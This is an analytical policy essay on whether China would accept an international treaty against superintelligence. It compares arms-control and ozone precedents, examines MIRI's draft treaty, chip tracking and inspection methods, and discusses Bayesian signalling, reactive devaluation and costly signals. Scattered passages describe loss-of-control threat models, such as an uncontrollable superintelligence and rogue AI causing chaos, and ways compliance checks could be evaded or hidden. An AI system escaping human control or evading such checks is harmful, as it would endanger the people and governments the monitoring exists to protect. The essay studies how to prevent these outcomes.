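China's record is good but not perfect. CFC-11 is a gas once widely used to make insulating foam, and by 2010 countries were supposed to have stopped producing it. In 2018 Stephen Montzka, of America's National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions had been rising since about 2012, probably because someone was making the gas again. Some Chinese foam makers then admitted to investigators from a campaign group that they used it, mainly because it was cheap.

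A year later Matthew Rigby, of the University of Bristol, and colleagues used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, enough to explain at least 40% to 60% of the global increase. The Chinese government inspected foam factories and promised to punish offenders, and by 2019 the emissions had fallen sharply.

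Nobody has shown that Beijing ordered or approved this production. More likely, small firms broke the law to save money and local officials failed to stop them. Foreign scientists could detect the violation without China's permission because the gas drifted out of the country. The government acted after they published the evidence.

### How far the comparisons reach

| | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Comprehensive test ban | Montreal Protocol |
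|---|---|---|---|
| China's position when it accepted | Had tested its first bomb 27 years earlier | Had far fewer tests than the United States | Used few CFCs per person, but use was growing |
| What it gave up | Helping other countries get the bomb | Further test explosions | CFCs, on a later deadline than rich countries |
| What it gained | Membership as a recognized nuclear power | A halt to American and Russian tests | Money, technology and extra time |
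| How others could check | Mostly by watching its exports | Monitoring stations around the world | Air samples taken outside China |

The nuclear comparison fails most seriously on timing. China already had nuclear weapons when it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, and the treaty has not stopped it from building up an arsenal of roughly 600 warheads. A limit on superintelligence would have to take effect before anyone had built it, so China would have to stop before it had finished, which it refused to do with nuclear weapons in 1963. China's conduct since 1992 is therefore weak evidence of how it would respond to such a limit.

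The same difference might make an AI treaty easier to accept in one respect. In 1963 the other powers had the bomb and meant to keep it. No country has superintelligence, so the United States and China would be giving up the same thing. In 1964 China's government said it would not have needed nuclear weapons if every country had given them up, though nobody ever tested that claim. An AI treaty would still leave the two countries unequal, because American companies would keep their better models and larger stock of chips. China accepted a comparable gap in the 1996 test ban, but by then it had enough weapons to deter an attack. A Chinese leader who believed that the United States could use its existing AI to overpower China would have no such reassurance.

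The ozone case shows that China can give up a useful technology when others help to pay for it, but the treaty's most successful feature, a ten-year exemption, would be dangerous in AI. Ten more years of Chinese CFCs did limited damage because the harm builds up gradually, whereas letting one country develop superintelligence for that long would defeat the purpose of a limit, since a single success could be enough to cause the harm. American developers might still stop a few months before Chinese ones, as Eli Lifland proposes, but China could not have a long exemption. Payment might be easier to copy, though it would have to compensate for something more valuable than CFCs, which no government expected to decide a war and for which chemical companies could sell substitutes. Ordinary AI products might be a substitute for superintelligence if China mainly wants better factories and hospitals,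 but not if it wants military superiority.

Neither nuclear treaty has required China to open its weapons laboratories to foreign inspectors. But China does not refuse inspections on principle. In 1997 it ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, which is more intrusive and lets inspectors visit chemical plants. A country that joins a treaty may still fail to control its own companies. In late 1995, three years after China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a subsidiary of its state nuclear corporation sold Pakistan 5,000 magnets suited to machines that enrich uranium. Chinese Foreign Ministry officials privately said they had not known about the sale. The United States held up loans for projects in China until May 1996, when China promised not to help nuclear facilities that were closed to international inspectors.

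Other countries would find a secret training run harder to detect than CFC-11 emissions or a nuclear test, because it sends no gas across borders and does not shake the ground. Even though CFC-11 can be measured in the air, scientists took about six years to report the increase in emissions and another year to locate the source of much of it. The American lead in AI is short enough that a violation unnoticed for even one year could change which country is ahead.

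## A draft treaty to prevent superintelligence, and what China would gain and lose

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, published the full text of a draft treaty that would stop anyone from building superintelligence. They think nobody knows how to control a superintelligence and that building one soon could kill everyone. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) explain the reasoning behind each of the treaty's 15 articles and admit that no government is ready to sign. The draft is specific enough to work out what China would gain and lose, and where it might suspect the United States of using the treaty to hold it back.

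### What the draft would require

The draft limits training by the amount of arithmetic it uses, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Nobody could use more than 10²⁴ FLOP (a one followed by 24 zeros) to train a new model, or more than 10²³ to train an existing model further. Any run above 10²² would need written approval from an American inspector and a Chinese inspector, both present at the site, and either could refuse. Smaller runs would need no permission.

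These limits are low. DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the proposed ceiling. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody can predict the size at which a model becomes dangerous, and because better methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability. They assume a threefold reduction each year. *The Closing Window*, by their MIRI colleague Barnett (2026), cites estimates from threefold to 60-fold. Even at the threefold rate, a developer could now match DeepSeek-V3 within the limit.

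Inspectors can't enforce a training limit unless they know where the chips are. Within 120 days, every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s (about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be in a declared and monitored site. Training on 16 H100s would take about two years to reach the limit, so smaller groups could stay where they were. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data center. Owners would keep their chips, large data centers would not have to move, and companies could keep selling access to existing models.

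The draft also restricts research, because a limit on computing power alone would fail as training methods improved. It covers work that would make general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, and work on better AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery, would still be allowed.

The United States and China would run the arrangement as the first two members of an Executive Council that acts only by consensus. Each could veto the decisions of the technical body that does the daily work. The treaty has no end date. It is meant to last until people know how to build superintelligence safely, which its drafters think could take decades.

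### When a government would join

A government has reason to join if the harm it expects to avoid (H) exceeds the advantage it gives up (A) plus the risk that others cheat (R), or H > A + R.

H is the fall in the chance of a catastrophe, multiplied by the loss a catastrophe would cause. A is what the government expects to gain by continuing to develop AI instead of accepting a freeze. A can be negative, because a country that expects to fall behind would be better off if everyone stopped. R is the chance that a rival cheats undetected, multiplied by the damage that would do.

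The numbers in the table are invented and only show how the comparison works. The loss from a catastrophe is 1,000 units throughout. In the first row, the government thinks the treaty would cut the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 2%, so H is 8% of 1,000, or 80. It also expects a 20% chance of undetected cheating, from which it would lose 100 units, so R is 20.

| What the government believes (all numbers invented) | H | A | R | A + R | Does it join? |
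|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The danger is near, and the gap with its rival will stay the same | 80 | 30 | 20 | 50 | Yes |
| Superintelligence is distant, and the gap will stay the same | 8 | 30 | 5 | 35 | No |
| The danger is near, but it will overtake the leader | 80 | 90 | 20 | 110 | No |
| The danger is near, and it will fall further behind | 80 | −20 | 20 | 0 | Yes |
| Superintelligence is distant, and it will fall further behind | 8 | −20 | 5 | −15 | Yes |
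| The danger is near, but its rival will probably cheat | 80 | 30 | 70 | 100 | No |

A government that thinks superintelligence is distant expects the treaty to prevent much less harm, and usually refuses. The exception, shown in the fifth row, is a country that is falling behind, which may want a freeze even if it doubts the danger. A government that fears superintelligence can still refuse if it expects to overtake its rival or expects its rival to cheat. China's decision to sign or refuse would therefore not prove whether Beijing was worried about superintelligence.

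In practice, the three quantities depend on one another. Someone who believes that no one would be able to control superintelligence will expect more harm without a treaty and less advantage from building it first. Even people who expect the winner to stay in control disagree about the size of the advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks it would be overwhelming. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, argues that a temporary lead in military AI would bring "only minimal rewards", because rivals copy digital technology quickly.

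It is hard to say which row describes China. An official who noticed that the gap grew on the harder tests in autumn 2026 might expect to fall further behind, while one who believed Zhang Yaqin's estimate of a two-to-three-month lag might expect to overtake. The treaty's length also matters, because if the freeze could last for decades, Chinese leaders have to consider where China would otherwise be in 2040, not just next year. They are spending heavily to build a chip industry that no longer depends on foreigners, so even a leader who admits that China is losing ground today may believe it would eventually take the lead.

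### Who loses from a freeze

Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's technological lead among the costs of their proposal, but a Chinese official could read the same text and conclude that it would make that lead permanent.

The official would have some good evidence. Nobody would have to delete an existing model, so American companies would keep the best ones, along with more chips to run them on. *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), a commentary from the American research organization RAND, argued that this larger stock of chips would matter greatly for economic growth even if Chinese models became equally good. Computing power determines how many people and businesses can use a model, as well as how large a model a company can train.

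The rules on chipmaking would also hurt China more. The draft restricts research into better ways of making AI chips, which matters most to a country whose manufacturers are behind. A country could buy chipmaking machines only if the Executive Council agreed, so the United States could veto any sale to China. China has denounced this kind of restriction since 2022, and would be accepting it by treaty if it signed.

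America would lose the chance to pull away, which is a larger but less certain loss. In written testimony to a congressional committee in 2026, Kyle Chan compared Alibaba's plan to invest a little over $53 billion in AI over three years with the $650 billion that four American companies planned to spend that year alone. Chan wrote that the United States would have the decisive advantage if computing power and the race to AGI decided everything. The treaty would remove most of that advantage in training. A data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents could reach the treaty's ceiling in little more than a day, and both countries have far more chips than that, so America's sevenfold advantage in computing power would not let it legally train a larger model than China could.

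Americans would also face most of the monitoring. As Barnett notes, most AI chips are in American data centers, so foreign inspectors would spend more time there than in China. American companies have more secrets for inspectors to discover, and their investors have paid for data centers expecting much better models.

The freeze therefore helps America if China would otherwise catch up, and helps China if American companies would otherwise pull away. On the evidence of late 2026, American companies seem more likely to pull away than China is to catch up over the next year or two, though not necessarily over the decades the treaty might last.

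AI progress since 2025 has given America more to lose from the draft treaty. The draft would let companies keep running existing models because, in August 2025, those models did not seem able to do much AI research. By May 2026, Claude was writing most of Anthropic's new code. If existing models can speed up the development of better ones, a freeze would also have to restrict how companies use existing models, and the most capable of these are American.

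But China would have trouble checking that the United States had complied. If the United States promised to switch off its most dangerous model, China could not confirm that every copy was gone. The largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive, and ordinary training leaves many copies on different machines. A frontier model might need 10,000 to 100,000 chips for training but only a few to run. Barnett calls verified deletion an unsolved problem.

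### Joining

China Central Television (CCTV), the state broadcaster, published a post around the start of September 2026 that many observers read as signaling China's conditions for AI talks. According to *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, one condition was to distinguish "a genuine security threat" from mere technological competition. Another was that America first prove that any rules applied equally to its own companies.

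The MIRI draft partly meets the first condition. It defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which is clearly more than a commercial rival. But the draft has no way to measure that ability in advance, so it uses computing power as a substitute. It treats any unauthorized training above the limit as an attempt to build superintelligence, even if a Chinese company was only trying to make a better shopping assistant.

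Scher and colleagues recommend preparations that would also trouble Beijing. They want governments to start tracking AI chips now, keep export controls up to date and keep the supply chain for advanced chips in a small group of countries. These steps would make a treaty easier to enforce, but they resemble existing controls so closely that a Chinese official could not tell whether America was preparing for a treaty or a longer race.

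Some of the terms would attract China. An equal vote with the United States on the council would formally recognize its status, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did. But this would be hard to reconcile with China's promise to developing countries of equal rights in AI, because under the draft two major powers would decide what everyone else may train, and countries that did not join could not buy AI chips.

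Taiwan might cause more difficulty than any of this, because its factories make most of the world's AI chips. Under the paper's proposal, Taiwan would accept inspections without joining the treaty, as it already does for its nuclear sites under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Beijing tolerates that arrangement but might object to one that covered Taiwan's most valuable industry.

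### Inspection

Under the draft, American inspectors could work inside Chinese data centers, examine training code and data, and interview Chinese researchers. Each government would have to protect whistleblowers from the other and offer them asylum. Both would also promise not to interfere with the lawful use of satellites, intercepted signals and cyber tools to check compliance.

China's security ministry would see much of this as spying. Anthropic's work with the National Security Agency would give Chinese officials reason to wonder what else an American verification team was looking for. American officials would have the same worry about Chinese inspectors at OpenAI.

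Technology could reduce the need for foreigners to see secrets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) compares two ways to keep track of chips. Inspectors could start counting them and installing cameras immediately. Or the chips could report their own location, which servers around the world would check by timing how quickly the chips answer their signals. This would keep inspectors out of the building, but anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its position. China would also have to trust hardware designed mostly in America, when scholars at Fudan have already warned of a backdoor in the H200.

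A more promising method would slow the connections between groups of chips. Chips must exchange far more data to train a large model than to answer users' questions. Inspectors could install slow connections and check that nobody had replaced them, without reading any code. Inspectors could also rerun a sample of a company's declared work and compare the results, but they would need a data center that both governments trusted not to leak. Scher and Thiergart call that "a tall order", and expect most methods to need years of development.

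Military sites are the hardest case. The MIRI draft allows less intrusive checks at sensitive facilities, though it acknowledges that other members might consider this unfair. Barnett warns that governments may refuse to open military data centers at all, and that a government expecting a treaty might hide a stockpile of chips. He cites the START treaties as evidence that rivals can accept intrusive checks. Under those treaties, Washington and Moscow monitored each other's nuclear sites despite deep distrust, though missiles are harder to hide than training runs.

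If either country suspected the other of hiding a data center, it could request a surprise inspection. The Executive Council would have to approve the request by consensus, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. This rule would protect China from Americans who used inspections to search for secrets, but it would also let either government keep inspectors away from a hidden data center.

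### Enforcement and exit

The draft would let a member take "Protective Actions" if it had credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence. Outside an emergency, the member would have to try measures such as sanctions first. As a last resort, it could sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb data centers, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. The council would review the attack afterward, but because it acts by consensus, the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself.

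The precedents that Scher and colleagues cite include the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran, the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran in June 2025. The United States took part in the last two and reportedly helped with the first. A Chinese official could therefore see the clause as advance permission for more such attacks, perhaps against countries friendly to China.

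An attack on China itself is much less likely. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over something that looked harmless, though they think one might risk war to stop the other from gaining a decisive advantage. But if neither would use force against the other, the threat of force does little to discourage cheating by the only two countries near the frontier. That would leave sanctions, which Washington already imposes on Chinese technology companies for other reasons.

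Leaving the treaty would be unusually hard. A country would have to give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year it would surrender or disable its larger groups of chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. It could still face Protective Actions afterward. These terms are meant to prevent a country from using its membership to build up an AI industry and then quitting, as North Korea did with its nuclear program under the Non-Proliferation Treaty before it tested a bomb.

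China might welcome a strict exit rule that bound future American presidents. The United States withdrew in 2019 from the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which was also meant to last indefinitely, saying that Russia had violated it. But if Washington decided to leave, nobody could easily make it hand over most of the world's AI chips. The paper mentions that each side could install a switch to disable the other's chips permanently. Engineers on each side would have to be certain that the other could not use its switch early.

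### Terms that might reassure China

The draft treaty already sets equal limits on training, which are the simplest answer to the charge that it is meant to contain China. The objection is that these limits apply only to future training. A rule that made everyone stop using older models would require a way to verify that the models had been deleted, which is a problem in itself.

Sharing the benefits would go further. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario describing what its authors think the world should do, according to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* points out that the plan would attract China by giving it access to algorithms, time for its companies to catch up and eventually a place near the frontier. Friedman thinks these concessions would make the plan unacceptable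 in Washington, but that Beijing would see a deal preserving a decisive American lead as "technologically enforced containment". This objection is serious because it applies even if each side understands the other's motives correctly.

One compromise might be for America to share medical discoveries or access to existing models, but not the algorithms used to train them. But that would do little to reassure a Chinese government that feared American military AI.

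China could gain the relief from chip controls that it has repeatedly asked for. The draft favors approving chip sales between members if inspectors track them, though it doesn't oblige Washington to lift its own controls. Anthropic made the main American objection in its May 2026 paper on the two countries' future, warning against helping China overtake democracies with "American compute". If China later left the treaty or cheated, it would have more chips to race with. Selling chips is less risky than selling the machines that make them, because chips become outdated within a few years while a factory can keep producing them. Washington could therefore offer China monitored chips and keep its limits on chipmaking machines, but Beijing might see that as an attempt to keep it dependent.

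Joint control of verification would address China's fear that inspectors were working for Washington. China would help choose the head of the technical body, receive all the information that body collected and have its own inspectors at American sites. But because both governments could veto decisions, either could refuse to approve inspections or training runs until it got its way in another dispute, such as one over Taiwan.

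Negotiators could also introduce the treaty in stages, starting with hotlines, disclosures about powerful systems and advance notice of large training runs. Trump and Xi have already agreed on an incident channel, and the Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommends using their governments' AI dialogue to prepare verification measures. Small steps would let each side watch how the other behaves before giving up anything important. But in the meantime chips would spread and training methods would improve, making the final limits harder to enforce.

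### Self-interest without trust

The Center for American Progress argues that the American and Chinese governments can discuss slowing AI development without trusting each other, as long as each understands how badly it could suffer if people lost control of AI. The Communist Party wants above all to stay in power, and a rogue AI that caused chaos across China could threaten its rule. The think tank believes Beijing is fairly confident about its own laboratories and worries more that an American one will rush out an uncontrollable model.

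If that is right, China has a selfish reason to want a treaty, because no Chinese law can slow down OpenAI. Rendall and colleagues likewise conclude that both countries have a vital interest in avoiding a race, which could end in defeat, war or the loss of human control. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* quotes the campaign group Pause AI, which expects China to want a treaty that guarantees other nations will stop too.

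These arguments show why China might value a treaty, but they give it no reason to believe that America was obeying one. A government can want both sides to stop and still keep going because it expects the other to cheat. Bessent came close to this position on 8 September 2026, when he said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Self-interest could lead the two governments to negotiate, but they would still need inspections, the part of an agreement that suspicion damages most.

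Some Americans think China would sign and then evade the rules. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a conservative defense think tank, argues that China takes the benefits of trade agreements and uses its power to stop others from enforcing its obligations. It therefore expects AI rules to hurt the United States more than China. Trade is an imperfect comparison, because a country that breaks a tariff rule doesn't risk its own destruction. China's conduct under arms control treaties is more relevant, but mixed. China has announced no nuclear test since 1996, but one of its state companies sold Pakistan equipment suited to enriching uranium.

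### Enforcement inside China

If China's leaders intended to comply, they would still have to make companies and local officials obey. Under the MIRI draft, each government would have to find the chips on its territory and punish forbidden research. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan for a 20-year halt from the campaign group ControlAI, relies on national regulators independent enough of politicians to shut down a project. China has no such regulators because its agencies answer to the party.

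Local officials might protect an AI company that brought their city investment and prestige. During the campaign against air pollution that began in 2013, local governments in Hebei and Shandong underreported emissions and disabled monitoring equipment to protect their industries. Scientists later traced much of the illegal CFC-11 to the same two provinces. The cheating on air pollution declined after Beijing sent inspection teams that bypassed local officials. A company could similarly hide a forbidden training run, for example by splitting it into parts that each stayed below the limit and combining the results.

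China's central government can enforce rules strictly when it cares enough. International inspectors already visit Chinese civilian nuclear sites and work with agencies that are not independent of the party. The party also has committees inside many technology companies, which could watch for violations if Beijing told them to. The same central control would make cheating by the leadership harder to expose, since China has no independent courts or free press. That is one reason the draft relies heavily on foreign intelligence and whistleblowers.

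Smuggled chips, which make up about a third of China's computing power, would be an early test of its willingness to comply. Within 120 days, China would have to register the larger groups of these chips, with their locations and, where available, serial numbers. The technical body would pass the whole register to the United States, which could use it to trace the smugglers and punish the buyers. Chinese companies would have good reason to hide the chips unless the United States first promised not to prosecute or sanction anyone who declared them.

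## Why some limits are read as containment and others are not

China signed the Bletchley Declaration within weeks of a new round of American chip controls, so its government does not treat every limit on AI as an attempt to hold it back. The table compares 11 limits in date order, including older treaties on weapons and ozone.

| Limit | Who proposed it | Who had to comply | Did it keep others ahead of China? | American chip controls | Forum | China's response |
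|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban, 1963 | United States, Britain and Soviet Union | All members | Yes | None yet | Talks without China | Called it a fraud and refused |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | United States and Soviet Union | All members, with different duties | No, China could keep its bombs | None yet | Talks without China | Called it collusion, joined in 1992 |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Mainly industrialized countries | All members, poorer ones later | No, but it made catching up more expensive | None yet | Worldwide talks | Refused, joined in 1991 after others agreed to pay |
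| Comprehensive test ban, 1996 | Many countries | All members | Yes | None yet | Worldwide talks with China | Finished its tests, then signed |
| Chip controls, from 2022 | US government | Companies that sell to China | Yes | These are the limit | American regulation | Denounced them and retaliated |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Britain, as host | Nobody had to stop anything | No | In force | International summit | Signed |
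| Human control of nuclear decisions, 2024 | Both presidents | Both governments | No | In force, soon tightened | Presidents' meeting | Agreed |
| Anthropic's pause proposal, June 2026 | American company | Frontier laboratories in several countries | Yes | In force, but not in the proposal | Company report | Fudan researchers doubted the motive and the verification |
| Directive on two Anthropic models, June 2026 | US government | Anthropic | Slightly, for 18 days | In force | Government order | Commentators compared it to the Cold War |
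| Amodei's pacing plan, September 2026 | American company's chief executive | American companies first, then Chinese ones | Yes, on purpose | Part of the plan | Company essay | Ministry warned against fear-mongering, and a state newspaper alleged containment |
| AI dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Both governments | Both governments | No | In force | Presidents' meeting | Agreed and publicized it |

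Most of the AI limits that drew an accusation of containment protected an American lead, while none of the limits China accepted did. But the accepted limits required China to give up almost nothing, and Chinese officials took part in the talks where governments agreed on them. Americans wrote the chip controls, the June directive and both of Anthropic's proposals without China. We can't tell from the AI cases alone whether China objects to staying behind, to giving something up or to having no say.

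In 1968 China refused a nuclear treaty that would have let it keep its bombs and build more, partly because other countries had concluded it without China. In 1996 it signed a nuclear test ban that preserved a large American advantage, after taking part in the negotiations. Having a say in a limit may therefore matter to China, and another country's lead may not be enough to make it refuse. This is weak evidence, because much else had changed in China between 1968 and 1996.

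Chip controls have been in force since October 2022, so their existence can't explain why China accepted one AI limit and attacked another. But the proposals differed in whether they paired the limit with those controls, as Amodei's did in September. Anthropic's June report is a useful comparison because it came from Amodei's company and would also have left American laboratories ahead. The Fudan researchers who replied to it stopped short of alleging containment, while contributors to the *Global Times* alleged it in response to Amodei in September. But the two episodes also differed in other ways. Amodei wrote with open hostility toward China's government, other American executives had backed him, and the replies to him came from newspaper writers rather than academics, in the weeks before a summit.

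No American government has offered to accept a limit that would reduce its lead, or to lift chip controls in return for Chinese restraint, though a treaty against superintelligence might need both.

### What chip controls tell a Chinese official

A Chinese official can't observe the motive behind an American offer but can observe what Washington does about chips. By Bayes' rule, how far those actions should change the official's belief about the motive depends on how much likelier they would be if the motive were one thing rather than another.

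Suppose the official starts at even odds that an offer is sincere, meaning that the United States fears the AI itself and is not simply trying to hold China back. Suppose also that a sincere America would keep its chip controls 30% of the time, and a containing America 90%. These numbers are invented. Out of 200 such offers, 100 would be sincere, and Washington would keep the controls in 30 of those. It would also keep them in 90 of the 100 insincere cases. So only 30 of the 120 offers that came with controls would be sincere, and the official's belief should fall from 50% to 25%. As a formula:

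(0.5 × 0.3) ÷ (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.25

If Washington lifted the controls, 70 of the 80 offers that came without them would be sincere, and belief should rise to 87.5%.

The result changes a good deal if either kind of America has other reasons for what it does about chips.

| Assumption (all numbers invented) | Starting belief in sincerity | Sincere America keeps controls | Containing America keeps controls | Belief if it keeps them | Belief if it lifts them |
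|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 50% | 30% | 90% | 25% | 87.5% |
| A sincere America has other reasons to keep them | 50% | 80% | 90% | 47% | 67% |
| A containing America has other reasons to lift them | 50% | 30% | 60% | 33% | 64% |
| The official is already suspicious | 10% | 30% | 90% | 4% | 44% |

A sincere American government might still keep the controls because it worried about China's army or because Congress insisted. If the official knew that, the controls would be almost no evidence that the offer was insincere. Lifting them would also be less persuasive than in the first example, because even a sincere government would seldom lift them.

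The H200 sales gave Chinese officials little reason to think that Trump had stopped trying to keep China behind. Washington was to receive a share of the revenue, and a government that wanted to contain China might be just as willing to lift some controls for money.

In the last row, lifting the controls still leaves a suspicious official thinking that the offer is probably insincere. It might take several concessions to change that person's mind. The official could also become too suspicious by counting the same evidence more than once. The chip rules of 2022, 2023 and 2024 came from one policy. Someone who started at even odds that the offer was sincere would drop to 25% after counting the rules as one reason for doubt, but to less than 4% after counting them as three independent reasons.

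Real officials' starting beliefs probably affect how they read the evidence. Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2020) argue in *The Price of Peace* that people embrace information that fits their existing beliefs and dismiss information that doesn't, so how much a country seems to give up by sending a signal depends partly on who is judging it. A distrustful official might decide that lifting the controls was a trick, or that America gave up nothing by doing it. In the table, that official would start from 10% and would also think that an America trying to contain China was quite likely to lift the controls.

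The example also leaves out an American government that both fears superintelligence and wants to keep China behind, which is roughly Amodei's position. Such a government would keep its chip controls almost as often as one that cared only about containment, so chip policy would hardly help the official tell the two apart. The official would learn more from the terms of the offer, especially whether American companies had to slow down before Chinese ones did.

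### When a rival is named as the author

People tend to rate a proposal lower when they hear that an adversary made it. Constance Stillinger and Lee Ross called this *reactive devaluation* in the 1980s. *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution* (Ross, 1995) discusses it as an obstacle to settling disputes.

Stillinger and colleagues asked pedestrians in the United States about a plan for drastic nuclear cuts by both superpowers. When the researchers attributed the plan to President Reagan, 90% thought it would favor the United States or treat both sides evenly. The figure was 80% when they attributed it to unnamed policy analysts and 44% for the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. Compared with the analysts, Gorbachev's name lowered the figure by 36 points, while Reagan's raised it by only ten.

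The pedestrians may have been reasoning sensibly. Someone who knows little about missiles can reasonably guess that a Soviet leader would not propose cuts that hurt the Soviet Union. Ross accepted that when people are unsure what a proposal is worth, it makes sense for them to consider who supports it.

*Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* (Maoz, Ward and colleagues, 2002) found the same pattern with real peace plans. Israeli Jews rated an Israeli-written plan less favorably when told it came from the Palestinians than when told it came from the Israeli government. In another study, Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs both rated a Palestinian plan lower when they thought it came from the other side.

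Political views mattered as well as nationality. Arabs and Jewish "hawks" thought a proposal from Israel's dovish government was relatively bad for their own people, but Jewish "doves" did not. By analogy, a Chinese scientist's recommendation might not make an American proposal much more acceptable to a security official who already thought such scientists naive.

Maoz and colleagues also explored whether people interpret a proposal's terms differently depending on who they think wrote it. If they do, vague wording is a particular problem between rivals. For example, the September agreement doesn't define "incident", so a suspicious reader in either country could assume the worst meaning.

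Later evidence is weaker. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) tested reactive devaluation and two other biases in small groups, because governments rarely leave foreign policy to one person. Participants either decided alone (760 individuals), discussed the question in online chatrooms as equals (406 groups), or did so as advisers to a leader who made the final choice (365 groups).

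Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed these results in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* and found no statistically significant devaluation, either among people who decided alone or among groups with a leader. This suggests that the 36-point penalty for Gorbachev's name is a poor guide to what happens in general, though it doesn't prove that the effect is absent. Advice and discussion did not significantly weaken the biases that did appear, so a committee is not a reliable way to correct them.

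Zhu and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether simulated people could predict such results. Without a personal profile, OpenAI's GPT-4o rated the adversary's proposal lower, although the human participants had shown no significant effect. With profiles based on real respondents, it matched the human result for individuals. But in groups with a leader, the name of the proposal's author had a significant effect on the simulated participants, in the opposite direction from the small and uncertain effect on humans. These mismatches are a reason for caution about using simulations to predict how China's leaders would react.

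These experiments are weak evidence about the Chinese government. Their participants were members of the public who had no responsibility for the outcome, whereas officials have staff, intelligence reports and time to study a text. Researchers also assigned the author's name at random. In real negotiations, authors usually write terms that suit themselves, so some suspicion is justified.

Chinese readers might also dislike a proposal, regardless of who wrote it, because America would gain more from it than China would. Nguyen, Sattler and Schweinberger (2022), in *Power Transitions and International Economic Cooperation*, ran parallel survey experiments in China and the United States and traced tension over trade to citizens' growing concern about unequal gains. Having the United Nations or a Chinese university present the same text might help a lot if the main problem is the author's name,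 but it would help very little if the main problem in AI, as in trade, is unequal gains.

The AI cases weakly suggest that China reads a limit as containment because of unequal gains rather than because of who proposes it. American officials proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents, and China agreed within days. Ma Jihua's complaint that leaders "want everyone else to slow down" would also apply to a proposal written in Geneva. There is some evidence that the proposer matters, since Chinese state radio let the scholar Diao Daming talk about managing the pace of AI soon after Amodei's essay had met with hostility. But Diao, unlike Amodei, did not suggest that China stay behind, so the different reactions may not have been due to who was speaking.

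### How a country in the lead could show restraint

A government can try to overcome suspicion with a costly signal, an act whose costs would probably deter it if its intentions were different. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2021) distinguishes four kinds, according to when the government bears the costs and whether its later behavior changes them. A government bears *sunk costs* immediately and can't recover them. It bears *installment costs* later, whatever it does. *Tying hands* means arranging to bear costs later only if it breaks its word, for example by making a promise in public. It bears *reducible costs* immediately but can partly recover them through its later actions.

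CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, has applied these categories to AI. A public commitment to test models ties a government's hands, while a new testing facility is a sunk cost. Accounting for the chips in data centers for years is an installment cost. Spending to make models easier to interpret is a reducible cost, because it can pay for itself over time.

Reassuring another country is harder than threatening it. A country that really intends to fight can often say so without giving anything up. But to show that it means no harm, a country usually has to give up something that even a peaceful government would like to keep, such as a weapon or a lead over other countries.

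*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could. This is an extreme case, and the paper does not discuss offers to limit AI, but China would have to ask whether it could trust the United States to show similar restraint under any limit that preserved a US lead.

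Patell and Guest describe two obstacles. First, a government that expected to dominate the world might not care about damaging its reputation or losing a few hundred billion dollars. Second, governments change their minds. Less than two months after comparing fears about AI to hoaxes, Trump announced "joint guardrails" with China, and another president could reverse that. An adversary may also assume that anyone would become more aggressive once they could dominate.

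According to one argument, sunk costs, meaning costs America accepts up front to signal peaceful intentions, would do little to reassure China. An aggressive America would have even more reason than a peaceful one to keep its rivals calm while it built an AI system that gave it a decisive advantage, so it would gladly accept the same costs. The argument is convincing when the cost is money, but less so when it is a pause in AI development, because a pause would use up the lead that an aggressive government hoped to exploit. China would still need to know that the pause was real.

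The table lists several of the measures Patell and Guest discuss, along with two that relate more directly to a limit: easing chip controls, and the pause that Eli Lifland wants America to begin before negotiating.

| Measure | Cost to the United States | How it could fail or be exploited |
|---|---|---|
| Promise publicly to respect other countries' sovereignty | Damage to its reputation if it breaks the promise | A dominant America might not care |
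| Write that promise into the rules for how American AI models behave | Research, and less freedom to use its own models | Users could get around the rules, and engineers could remove them |
| Make the president consult Congress before a first strike | Speed and secrecy | A strike that was very short or used no soldiers might fall outside the law |
| Give Congress more oversight of secret AI weapons programs | Some secrecy | Rivals might conclude that such weapons were close and hurry to build their own |
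| Keep American AI chips in a country it does not control | The chips, if it breaks its promise | America might take them back by force |
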